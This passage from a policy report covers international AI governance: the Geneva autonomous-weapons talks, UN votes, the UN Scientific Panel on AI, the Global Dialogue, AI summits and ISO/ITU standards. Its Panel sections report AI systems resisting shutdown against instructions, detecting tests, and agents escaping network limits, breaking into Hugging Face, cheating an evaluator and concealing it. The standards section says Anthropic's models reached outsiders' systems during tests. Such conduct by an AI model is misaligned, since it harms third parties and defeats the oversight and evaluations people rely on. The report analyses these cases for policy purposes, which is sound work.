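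A drone that hunts for tanks would fall outside China's definition if its operator could switch it off. China can therefore support a ban and keep almost every autonomous weapon an army might want. In September it accepted the expert group's report, which included a description of such weapons that Italy's delegate called broad, but the report did not commit any country to a ban.

### Five days and a night in Geneva

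Russia first objected to how observers took part in the meetings, not to anything about weapons. The European Union, an observer, often condemns the war in Ukraine when it speaks. In the week before the conference, Russia refused to approve the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". Under Russia's terms, the whole observer session would have to stop if any party complained of a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto", and the United States objected too. Both meetings ended without an agenda, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks*.

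The same dispute blocked the review conference's agenda on Monday and forced the chair to cancel some formal sessions. Much of the bargaining took place in private. By midweek, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording of Schialer's proposal changed. By Thursday evening, delegations had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon, a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term that few people in the room seemed to understand. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said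 he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

The treaty's supporters then gave way several times in one night. In place of a protocol, they accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding parts and "the presumption of a protocol", and then they gave up the presumption. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both phrases had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

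Russia may not be the only country to blame, although it held out longest over the final words. The United States had proposed a non-binding result from the start, so if Russia had been more flexible, the United States might still have refused a binding one. It might also have found itself isolated and under pressure from its European allies.

### What the new mandate is worth

The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write its text. The parties will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol, and that decision also needs consensus. The mandate does not specify which weapons the text should forbid, or whether it must forbid any.

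Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. He told reporters it showed that multilateral diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results" (Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). He expects the group to work out which weapons the law already forbids and which others governments could regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

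The Red Cross said it "regrets" that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the result watered down. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, one of the seven sponsors, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Armies have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Campaigners say drones have struck targets independently in a few cases, but that such use is not yet widespread.

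The argument over verbs can obscure Thöni's point that the previous mandate asked for elements of an instrument, while this one asks for the instrument itself, with a deadline. But the 2021 mandate also used the word "elaborate", and opponents can draw out the talks for two years under that word as easily as they did for the last three under "formulate". Stop Killer Robots (2026) had campaigned for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and urged governments to reject anything without a specified outcome, but none of the governments that support a treaty used its veto to do so.

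The mandate passes only the easiest of the four tests of cooperation between rivals. The United States, China and Russia all accepted it, but it does not require any of them to do or avoid anything specific. A better result is possible in 2028, particularly on a narrow prohibition. A binding protocol with real limits looks unlikely unless the American or Russian position changes.

### The majority route

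No single state can veto a decision in the General Assembly, and supporters of new rules have worked there since 2023. That year the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 164 to 5 for an Austrian draft resolution on autonomous weapons. The draft only asked the Secretary-General to collect views and report back. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

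American diplomats warned that the Assembly should not undercut the Geneva group, so their yes vote did not mean that the United States wanted to move the subject to New York. James Lewis, then at CSIS, told Breaking Defense that the warning was "pretty much what the Russians said" when they voted no, and that the Americans had simply "played it better".

In December 2024 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on military AI more generally, which the Netherlands and South Korea proposed. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and requested another report. The vote was 159 to 2, with the United States and China in favour and Russia and North Korea against.

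The United States then changed sides on autonomous weapons, voting no in 2025 and again on 29 October 2026. The 2026 draft, which called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", passed in committee by 163 votes to 5, with nine abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it, but China did not.

The total was almost the same as in 2023, although the country with the most advanced military AI had switched sides. Three weeks later, the review conference could not even agree on the word "negotiations".

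The 163 votes also overstate support for a treaty. The resolution asked for "an instrument" without saying it should be binding, so a government that preferred guidelines could vote for it. About 100 states backed binding rules at the conference. The vote still shows which governments oppose negotiations, and it includes the roughly one third of UN members that have not joined the CCW.

### Voluntary declarations

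A third route is a text that each government can choose whether to sign, which requires neither consensus nor a vote. In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. The hosts had not invited Russia.

At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present signed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

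The United States had also used the Hague summit to launch its own political declaration on military AI. The declaration covers systems from drones to logistics software, and asks governments for measures including legal reviews, testing, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. By November 2023, 45 other countries had joined, including Britain, France, Hungary, Libya and Turkey, but China had not. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that China was trying to counterbalance American efforts to set the standards, and that it considered "responsible" a politically charged word.

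A declaration that no one can veto may still lose content as its sponsor seeks signatures. The first version of the American declaration promised to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. American officials removed that promise after consultations so that it would not deter other governments from signing.

A declaration can still improve practice among the countries that sign it, especially those with smaller armies that have no rules of their own. It does much less between rivals. The American text largely generalised policies the Pentagon already had, so signing it required little change in Washington, and China had no wish to endorse an American model. The REAIM summits, all hosted by American allies, began with the support of both powers but lost it within three years.

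### Leaving the convention

Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged governments just before the conference to prepare a "parallel process" outside the CCW. The models for this are the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but would not ban them, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, which they finished within a year. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 review conference failed to agree on negotiations, and a treaty followed in 2008. The United States, China and Russia have joined neither treaty.

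Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them has almost stopped. These treaties have also had some influence beyond their members. In 2014 the United States said it would no longer use anti-personnel mines except on the Korean peninsula. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped production in 2016, partly because the political climate had made it hard to get sales approved.

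The war in Ukraine has weakened the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Russia has used both weapons heavily there, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with both. Donald Trump's first administration dropped the American limits on mines in 2020, and Joe Biden restored them in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. The bans have worked better for governments that had little need of the weapons than for those that expect to fight a neighbour that kept them.

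Autonomous weapons are probably a harder case than either. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which gives an army a strong reason to let the drone finish the attack by itself. Inspectors can recognise a mine, but they may not be able to tell an autonomous drone from a piloted one, because the two may differ only in their software. A treaty without the main producers could still stop its members from buying prohibited systems or supplying parts for them, and make banks wary of the companies involved. It could also include the definitions and prohibitions removed under the consensus rule. But it would do little to restrain the United States, China or Russia in a war with one another.

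Article 8 of the CCW offers one way to keep more of the UN's authority than a separate treaty conference would have. It lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. In September, Panama suggested exploring this option. But such a conference must adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus.

The other way around the consensus rule is through the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China abstained, then joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia has not joined. So a majority can adopt a treaty over a few objections, and a major power may join later, but the vote does not oblige it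 to.

Some supporters of binding rules oppose moving the talks to another forum. South Africa wants a protocol but warned in September that a move could deepen divisions. South Korea wants every major military power to take part. Russia called discussion in other forums "counterproductive", which suggests that the threat of a separate treaty may give Russia's opponents a little leverage.

Governments don't have to choose yet between the Geneva talks and a separate treaty. Canada's process for banning landmines took 14 months from invitation to signature. Supporters could judge the Geneva draft in late 2027 and, if it lacks substance, have their own treaty ready for signature soon after the expert group's mandate ends. However, agreeing on what counts as an autonomous weapon may take longer than defining a mine did.

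## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments arguing about autonomous weapons have little public evidence on how those weapons perform. For civilian AI, the General Assembly has set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who assess existing research. It has also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss the evidence. The UN stresses that every member state receives the Panel's assessments at the same time, however advanced its own technology.

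### When shared facts help

The theory behind the Panel is that experts from rival countries can agree on the facts, and that their governments will then argue from the same facts. In a Cold War precedent, scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and six of their allies met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out whether anyone could test a nuclear weapon in secret. They agreed that a network of about 170 land-based posts and ten ships could detect most tests, and negotiations on a test ban began that autumn. The governments then argued for years over how many inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, partly because Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. New American data also suggested that underground tests were harder to detect than the scientists had thought, and the 1963 treaty did not ban them.

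An example with invented numbers shows how a panel's evidence can bring governments to agree. Suppose that an AI accident would do a government 10 points of harm, and that a safety measure to prevent it would do 1 point of harm. The measure is worth taking if the government puts the chance of an accident above 10%. One government starts at 20% and a more sceptical one at 4%. A panel then publishes evidence that is five times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. Under the standard rule for updating beliefs, the sceptic multiplies its odds by five, so its estimate rises from 4% to about 17% and both governments now want the measure.

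The same evidence can fail to persuade the sceptic for two reasons. If the sceptic suspects the experts of bias, it may treat the evidence as only twice as likely under the dangerous possibility as otherwise, which would raise its estimate to just under 8%. Or the sceptic may lose 5 points from the measure instead of 1, perhaps because its companies are ahead and would have to slow down. It would then have to believe that an accident was more likely than not, which would require evidence 24 times as likely under the dangerous possibility as otherwise.

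A scientific panel is most useful when governments are unsure about a danger and the remedy requires little sacrifice. The panel can't remove the temptation to cheat on an agreement, and it helps only governments that trust its members.

### Forty experts and a recorded vote

The Secretary-General picked the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN's digital office had reviewed the candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). The United States, China and Germany have two members each, the most of any country. Russia, Iran and Israel have one each. All members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

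The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American delegate had asked for a recorded vote, which is unusual for a list of scientists.

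She called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution that created both pass without a vote.

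This objection is mostly about interests and authority, so better evidence would not answer it. An American official who thinks the UN should not assess AI can hold that view whatever the Panel finds. The administration also voted against appointing the members, so it can dismiss their work more easily, although two of them are American.

Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the Russian member. Ukraine's delegate said this member had close links to Russian state institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. Members' ties to Western companies raise a similar problem. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, previously negotiated on AI at the UN for the developing countries' bloc.

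The Panel reviews existing research and is not allowed to tell governments what to do. It can't require companies or states to give it data. It also can't study military AI, and it has interpreted this restriction to also exclude the misuse of chemistry and biology where that concerns the military. Its listed donors, which do not include the United States or China, are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation.

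### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. The members had met in person for three days and held more than 60 online meetings. They described the report as a broad consensus, which did not commit each member to every point. The UN (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

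The Panel found that AI was improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models could also recognise when researchers were testing them, which makes good test results less reassuring. The Panel concluded that nobody had a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

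It also described who controls the technology. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91% of these models. The companies also design most of the safety tests and choose which results to show officials.

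Governments could draw opposite conclusions from those numbers. Developing countries may see them as a reason to share computing power. American officials may conclude that they can win a race, and Chinese officials may conclude that they have to catch up. In that case, the shared facts would make restraint harder.

Other findings vary by country. One American study found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 15%, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found almost no effect on jobs or wages. The Panel took the difference as evidence that institutions affect the outcome. Two governments could accept both studies and still adopt different policies.

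The Panel saw a serious problem with waiting for agreement on the facts, which it called the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. Guterres was firmer when the report came out, saying, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, *'The science is here'*, 2026).

Specialists already knew much of what was in the report, but it was new for experts from the United States, China and Russia to put their names to one account under a UN mandate. A critique in Tech Policy Press, an American online magazine, argued that the Panel should have made its internal disagreements more visible. It also pointed out that the Panel warned against developers testing their own systems but relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them.

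The second complaint is fair, but the Panel has few alternatives as long as it can't demand data. The first matters more for diplomacy. If American and Chinese members disagreed about the risk from freely downloadable models, for example, their governments would need to know whether they disagreed about the evidence or about how much risk to accept. The governments couldn't learn this from a broad consensus with no named dissents.

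### The brief on OpenAI's agents

The Panel can publish short briefs between its annual reports. It issued the first on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Panel's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes how the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel relied on disclosures by both companies and on an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator.

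In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Panel co-chair Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control: an AI system has a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it to do so. He said all three had now occurred outside a laboratory. The immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the Panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. The Panel gave no probability for a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping this incident did not mean more capable agents could be stopped.

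Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that this account blames the model for what a company did. They argued that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a developer gives a system a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. They also criticised the Panel for writing about agents as if they had motives, despite its disclaimer that words like "cheat" and "seek" were shorthand. They would rather make companies pay for the harm under ordinary liability law. The Panel had discussed that option but thought it would be difficult to prove causation and to cover losses too large for one firm.

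The two explanations are compatible, and the Panel concedes part of the critics' case in its remark about cybersecurity. But the explanations have different implications for diplomacy. American courts and regulators can deal with one company's carelessness, if that was the main cause. If the main cause was instead a training method that developers in both the United States and China use, the two governments share a problem and have a reason to exchange information about it. The Panel supports this second explanation by observing that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. However, one well-documented case can't show how common the problem is in either country.

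Two days after the brief came out, Bengio addressed the Security Council, where neither the United States nor China accepted a commitment. The two governments agreed that month to set up an incident channel between themselves, but they had probably been discussing it for some time, and there is no public evidence that the brief influenced them.

### How the climate panel differs

AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) compared the Scientific Panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988, but the two panels give governments very different roles.

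| | Climate panel | Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides what to study** | Governments agree on an outline | The experts, within the Assembly's mandate |
| **Who approves the summary** | Governments, line by line | The experts alone |
| **Time between main reports** | Six to seven years | One year, with briefs in between |
| **Who sets the working rules** | A plenary of all member governments | The founding resolution does not specify |

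Line-by-line approval lets governments remove findings that embarrass them. A 2014 climate report included charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Governments cut these charts from the summary that year, although the charts stayed in the full text. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that approval has become harder as climate politics has become more divisive. If the Panel had followed the same rule, the United States could have held up a brief about an American company, and China could have objected to the Panel's warnings about surveillance.

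But a government that has approved a sentence can't easily call it foreign propaganda in the next round of talks. Developing countries wanted a version of this approval process for AI, with a loose role in guiding the Panel and a larger one in nominating experts, but rich countries refused. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution. In February, Britain asked the experts to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules.

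The founders also wanted to keep UN staff from influencing the panel's content, because UN agencies compete with one another for AI work and donor money. The secretariat says it does not direct the science and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

The faster procedure is probably better for AI. A report that took six years would describe models that nobody used any more, and governments would have spent much of that time negotiating the summary. The drawback is that no government has formally accepted anything in the Panel's reports. Briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so a mistake in one could damage trust in the rest of the Panel's work.

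Formal acceptance of a panel's findings also has limits. American officials from both parties approved IPCC summaries for decades, but in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC. By then the main disputes in climate policy were over who should pay and how fast to act, and better evidence on warming could do little to settle them.

### Two days in Geneva

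The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the Panel's report came out. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers, and delegations from 163 countries. The UN had advertised the meeting as the first time that "every country has a seat at the table of AI". *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (Yang, 2026) reports that Guterres opened it with four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency.

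China used the session to promote the UN as the main channel for AI governance and to present itself as a leader in training for poorer countries. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said countries had a right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). The remark was probably aimed at US efforts to spread American chips and models. China sells such products too and would benefit from the same right. Jia also invited delegates to China's own AI conference, which suggests China doesn't rely on the UN alone.

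The American government had already included the Dialogue in its complaint about overreach in February. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI at a summit in New Delhi the same month. Before the United States and China reached any question about AI itself, they were therefore divided over whether the forum should exist.

The session produced no negotiated text. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary and released it on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

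- AI offers large benefits for development, if governments weigh them against the risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who can develop and govern AI, and closing them needs sustained investment.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

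The co-chairs also recorded that governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance, which are most of what a negotiation would have to settle. Their summary doesn't bind the countries it describes, and they could report "convergence" in it without any country signing.

Child protection stood out in the summary, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The Panel had told delegates of an estimate that people had used AI to make sexual images of 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries. It also reported that a British monitoring group had assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. Guterres told the opening session that any future agreement must put safety first, especially children's safety, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for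 building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

Child sexual abuse imagery is an attractive subject for rivals because neither gains an advantage from it. For the same reason, a general promise to act against it would show little. American and Chinese law already forbid most such images, so both governments could sign without changing anything. They would have to do more if they promised something new, such as sharing the digital fingerprints that let companies recognise known images.

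The next session will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. They have a harder job than their predecessors. According to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These understandings will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The first co-chairs needed careful diplomacy just to keep every country's support for the list of themes, and the committee vote on Russia's draft in November has not made consensus easier.

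### The summits and their report

Governments held a separate series of AI meetings before the UN's. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India followed. The hosts chose whom to invite, and each government decided whether to sign the final text.

| Summit | United States | China | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley, November 2023** | Signed | Signed | Declaration on AI risks by 28 countries and the EU |
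| **Seoul, May 2024** | Signed | Did not sign | Ministers' statement, and safety promises by 16 companies |
| **Paris, February 2025** | Declined | Signed | Statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, with about 60 signatories |
| **New Delhi, February 2026** | Signed | Signed | Voluntary declaration with more than 80 signatories |

The declarations changed little. Bletchley was a diplomatic success because the United States and China signed the same warning about frontier AI, but the warning did not oblige them to do anything. On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, discussed testing new models with the companies that made them. The United States also endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit, where Kratsios rejected global governance. Governments could sign both declarations because every measure in them was voluntary.

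The summits achieved more with companies. In Seoul, 16 developers, including one from China, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks before the next summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first plans in the days before the Paris summit. OpenAI and Anthropic already had theirs, so they had less to do to keep the promise. Anyone could check whether a company had published its plan by the deadline, but a published plan doesn't prove that the company follows it. The Bletchley summit also helped advance the British and American institutes that test frontier models, which the two governments announced around that time.

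The series also produced the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and governments commissioned at Bletchley. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to the second, with advisers from some 30 countries, including China. The United States had taken part in the first edition but declined to back the second.

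At a New Delhi session on the report, Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a major change since the previous year, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The Scientific Panel, which he also co-chairs, cites the Safety Report several times in its preliminary report, so the two don't provide fully independent confirmation of each other. But the Safety Report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the Panel also has to assess its benefits and effects on development, and answers to the whole General Assembly.

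The United States withdrew from the Safety Report even though the UN doesn't run it, which suggests that the American objection to the Panel isn't only about the UN. The administration seems to object more broadly to international assessments of AI risk, or at least to see little benefit in backing them.

### Lowest common denominator or legitimacy

Critics of universal forums expect them to produce only what the least willing member will accept. The four convergences from Geneva fit that description well, since almost any government could endorse them and none requires a government to do or stop doing anything specific. The NYU Center on International Cooperation, which supports the Dialogue, accepts that the Dialogue's inclusiveness makes agreement on substance harder.

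The case for the UN rests on its legitimacy. Other forums may be quicker, but only the UN includes every country on formally equal terms. This is a substantial change for the 118 states that had no part in the earlier initiatives. Legitimacy could also help when many countries must adopt the same method for reporting AI incidents, since they may accept one more readily from a body they belong to than from a group of rich countries.

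It is much less useful for restraint between the United States and China. Neither country needs the approval of 161 other delegations to limit its own AI programmes, and that approval would not make either trust the other. The American government also still disputes that the UN has any legitimacy on this subject, despite a recorded vote of 117 to 2.

The critics may be partly wrong about the cause. The Bletchley summit involved only 28 countries and the EU, yet it produced a declaration about as general as anything from Geneva. The text that the United States and China both signed in New Delhi was entirely voluntary. If smaller meetings produce similar wording whenever both powers have to agree, the number of countries can't be the main reason. The two powers' unwillingness to accept limits is a better explanation, and moving the talks elsewhere would not change that.

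The Scientific Panel avoids the problem in another way, because it needs no government's consent to publish a finding. It could state that an American company had neglected basic cybersecurity, a statement the Dialogue would have struggled to adopt. The Panel must present its work at every session of the Dialogue, so the new co-chairs could ask governments to respond to particular findings instead of making general statements. If they asked a government whether its developers must report an escaped agent, and to whom, it would have to give an answer that others could check.

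## Technical standards, health, disaster and training partnerships

American and Chinese engineers kept writing AI standards together while ministers argued over who should govern AI. Since 2018 they have shared a committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

According to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025), the parent committee created SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok, and SC 42 held its first session in Beijing. The American standards institute, ANSI, runs the secretariat. The chair, Wael Diab, is also American, though he was working for the Chinese company Huawei when he took the post. By September 2025 SC 42 had 49 national institutes as voting members, more than 800 experts and 40 published documents.

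China takes the work seriously. Its national counterpart to SC 42 drew more than 400 people to a three-day meeting in December 2025, according to *SAC/SC42 2nd Standards Week 2025* (2026), published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. American, Chinese and Russian delegates had attended the parent committee's meeting in Chengdu a month earlier, and all three countries were still voting members in May 2026.

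### How ISO/IEC 42001 became a standard

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. The organisation must set a policy, assign responsibility to named people, assess the risks to itself and to the people its systems affect, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The standard does not set performance requirements for particular models.

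A standard of this kind goes through four main stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposal** | National institutes vote on whether to start | Two thirds in favour, and at least five willing to supply experts |
| **Committee draft** | Experts write and revise, and institutes comment | No sustained opposition on important points |
| **Draft standard** | Institutes vote over 12 weeks | Two thirds of the committee's voting members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
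| **Final draft** | Institutes vote yes or no over eight weeks | The same two thresholds |

ISO ignores abstentions in the last two votes, along with any no vote that comes without a technical reason.

Because ISO/IEC 42001 sets rules for management, its supporters also had to show in a separate study that organisations needed it. SC 42's working group on foundational standards drafted it. *SC 42*, an encyclopedia article, lists a Canadian as head of that group, an American as head of the data group and a Chinese expert as head of the group on computing methods. Voting on the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, and ISO published the standard later in December.

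No single country can block a text under these rules. If all 49 current voting members and nobody else took part, it would take 13 no votes to stop a draft, so the United States, China and Russia could not do so even together. Any one of the three can block a text in the autonomous weapons talks. Formal objections don't stop the work either. At a meeting in Versailles in October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) assigned a technical report to a working group, gave it a Korean editor and recorded France's objection.

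A government can accept losing an ISO vote because ISO standards are voluntary. A delegate also gains little political credit at home for voting against a rival's draft, because ISO sends ballot results to its members but doesn't normally publish them.

### What organisations did with it

China issued 42001 as a national standard in 2024 without changing the content. Amazon's cloud business was certified that November and Anthropic in January 2025, and Alibaba's cloud business is also certified. European standards bodies began a project to adopt the text in September 2025, according to *Information technology*, an entry from DIN, the German standards institute. SC 42 has also published rules for the auditors who issue certificates, so that certificates issued in China and the United States should be roughly equivalent.

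A common checklist spares companies that sell in many countries from repeated audits, so agreeing on one is an easy coordination problem. The commitment is also specific, and an auditor can check it.

It is much less certain that 42001 makes anyone behave more safely. A certificate shows that a company has procedures and follows them. Anthropic had held one for over a year when it reported that its models had reached outsiders' real systems during tests. The European Union decided that 42001 was not enough for its AI Act, which is concerned with harm to the public from products, and asked for a separate standard on quality management. Experts from rival countries did agree on 42001, but it does not require either government to give anything up.

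The committees have had less success where each side already has its own format. Since September 2025 Chinese law has required labels on AI-generated content, including hidden labels that follow a Chinese national standard. Many American companies use Content Credentials, a format from an industry coalition that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Either side would have to rebuild its systems to adopt the other's format.

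### Facial recognition at the ITU

Companies can also use standards bodies to help sell their products. In December 2019 the *Financial Times*, citing leaked documents, reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Many governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt ITU standards as policy, often because they can't afford to write their own. A supplier whose product already matches the standard then has an advantage in those governments' tenders. Human rights groups complained that the drafts went beyond technical matters and described how the authorities might use the equipment.

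Most of the ITU's technical standards go through a fast track, in which a finished draft passes if nobody comments on it within four weeks. Someone has to read the draft to object to it, and few poorer countries or rights groups can afford to send experts to every meeting. American companies often focus on other bodies where they have more influence, such as the engineers' association IEEE. These absences account for some of China's influence at the ITU.

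When opponents do turn up, they can block a proposal. In 2019 Huawei and Chinese state bodies proposed a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, known as New IP, which critics feared would give governments more control over traffic. European and American delegations opposed it, and the ITU did not take it up as proposed.

Most engineers on these committees work for companies that hope to profit, but self-interest alone doesn't make a standard bad. A common plug is useful whoever patented it. Surveillance standards are different because they affect people who are neither buyers nor sellers and who usually have no representative in the meeting. China's companies and government would say, also correctly, that the same work helps developing countries get affordable technology.

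### Testing medical AI

*Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a study of 714 policy documents from four international organisations by Cambridge's Bennett School, argues for cooperation one field at a time because practical results would probably achieve more than a comprehensive agreement on principles. The ITU had already tried this approach in health and natural disasters.

In 2018 the ITU and the WHO started a focus group on AI for health. Anyone may join an ITU focus group, including people whose employers don't belong to the ITU, but the group can't adopt standards itself. Thomas Wiegand, a German engineer, chaired the health group, and one vice-chair came from a Chinese government research institute. The group met at Columbia University in New York in November 2018 and in Shanghai in April 2019.

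The group's founders wanted it to test medical AI programs independently. A developer would submit a program, such as one that looks for skin cancer in photographs, and the group would run it on cases the developer had never seen. A health ministry could then compare an American product with a Chinese one without relying on either company's figures, and neither company would have to publish its code. More than 20 teams worked on test methods for subjects from tuberculosis to snakebite.

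The group ran trial audits and built prototype software, but this did not grow into a routine testing service. Collecting medical images that are representative, private and correctly labelled is expensive, and a secret test set needs constant replacement. The group's documents have lasted better than its audits and software. Regulators, including US Food and Drug Administration officials, helped write advice on assessing medical AI, which the WHO published in October 2023. The group closed that year, and the WHO, the ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization replaced it with a permanent initiative.

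Hospitals did start using AI on the WHO's advice, but that advice came from its ordinary process for writing medical guidelines. In 2021 the WHO recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, after evaluating three products from India, the Netherlands and South Korea. This suggests that health ministries needed a clear recommendation about a particular use more than a general method for testing AI.

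### Forecasting disasters

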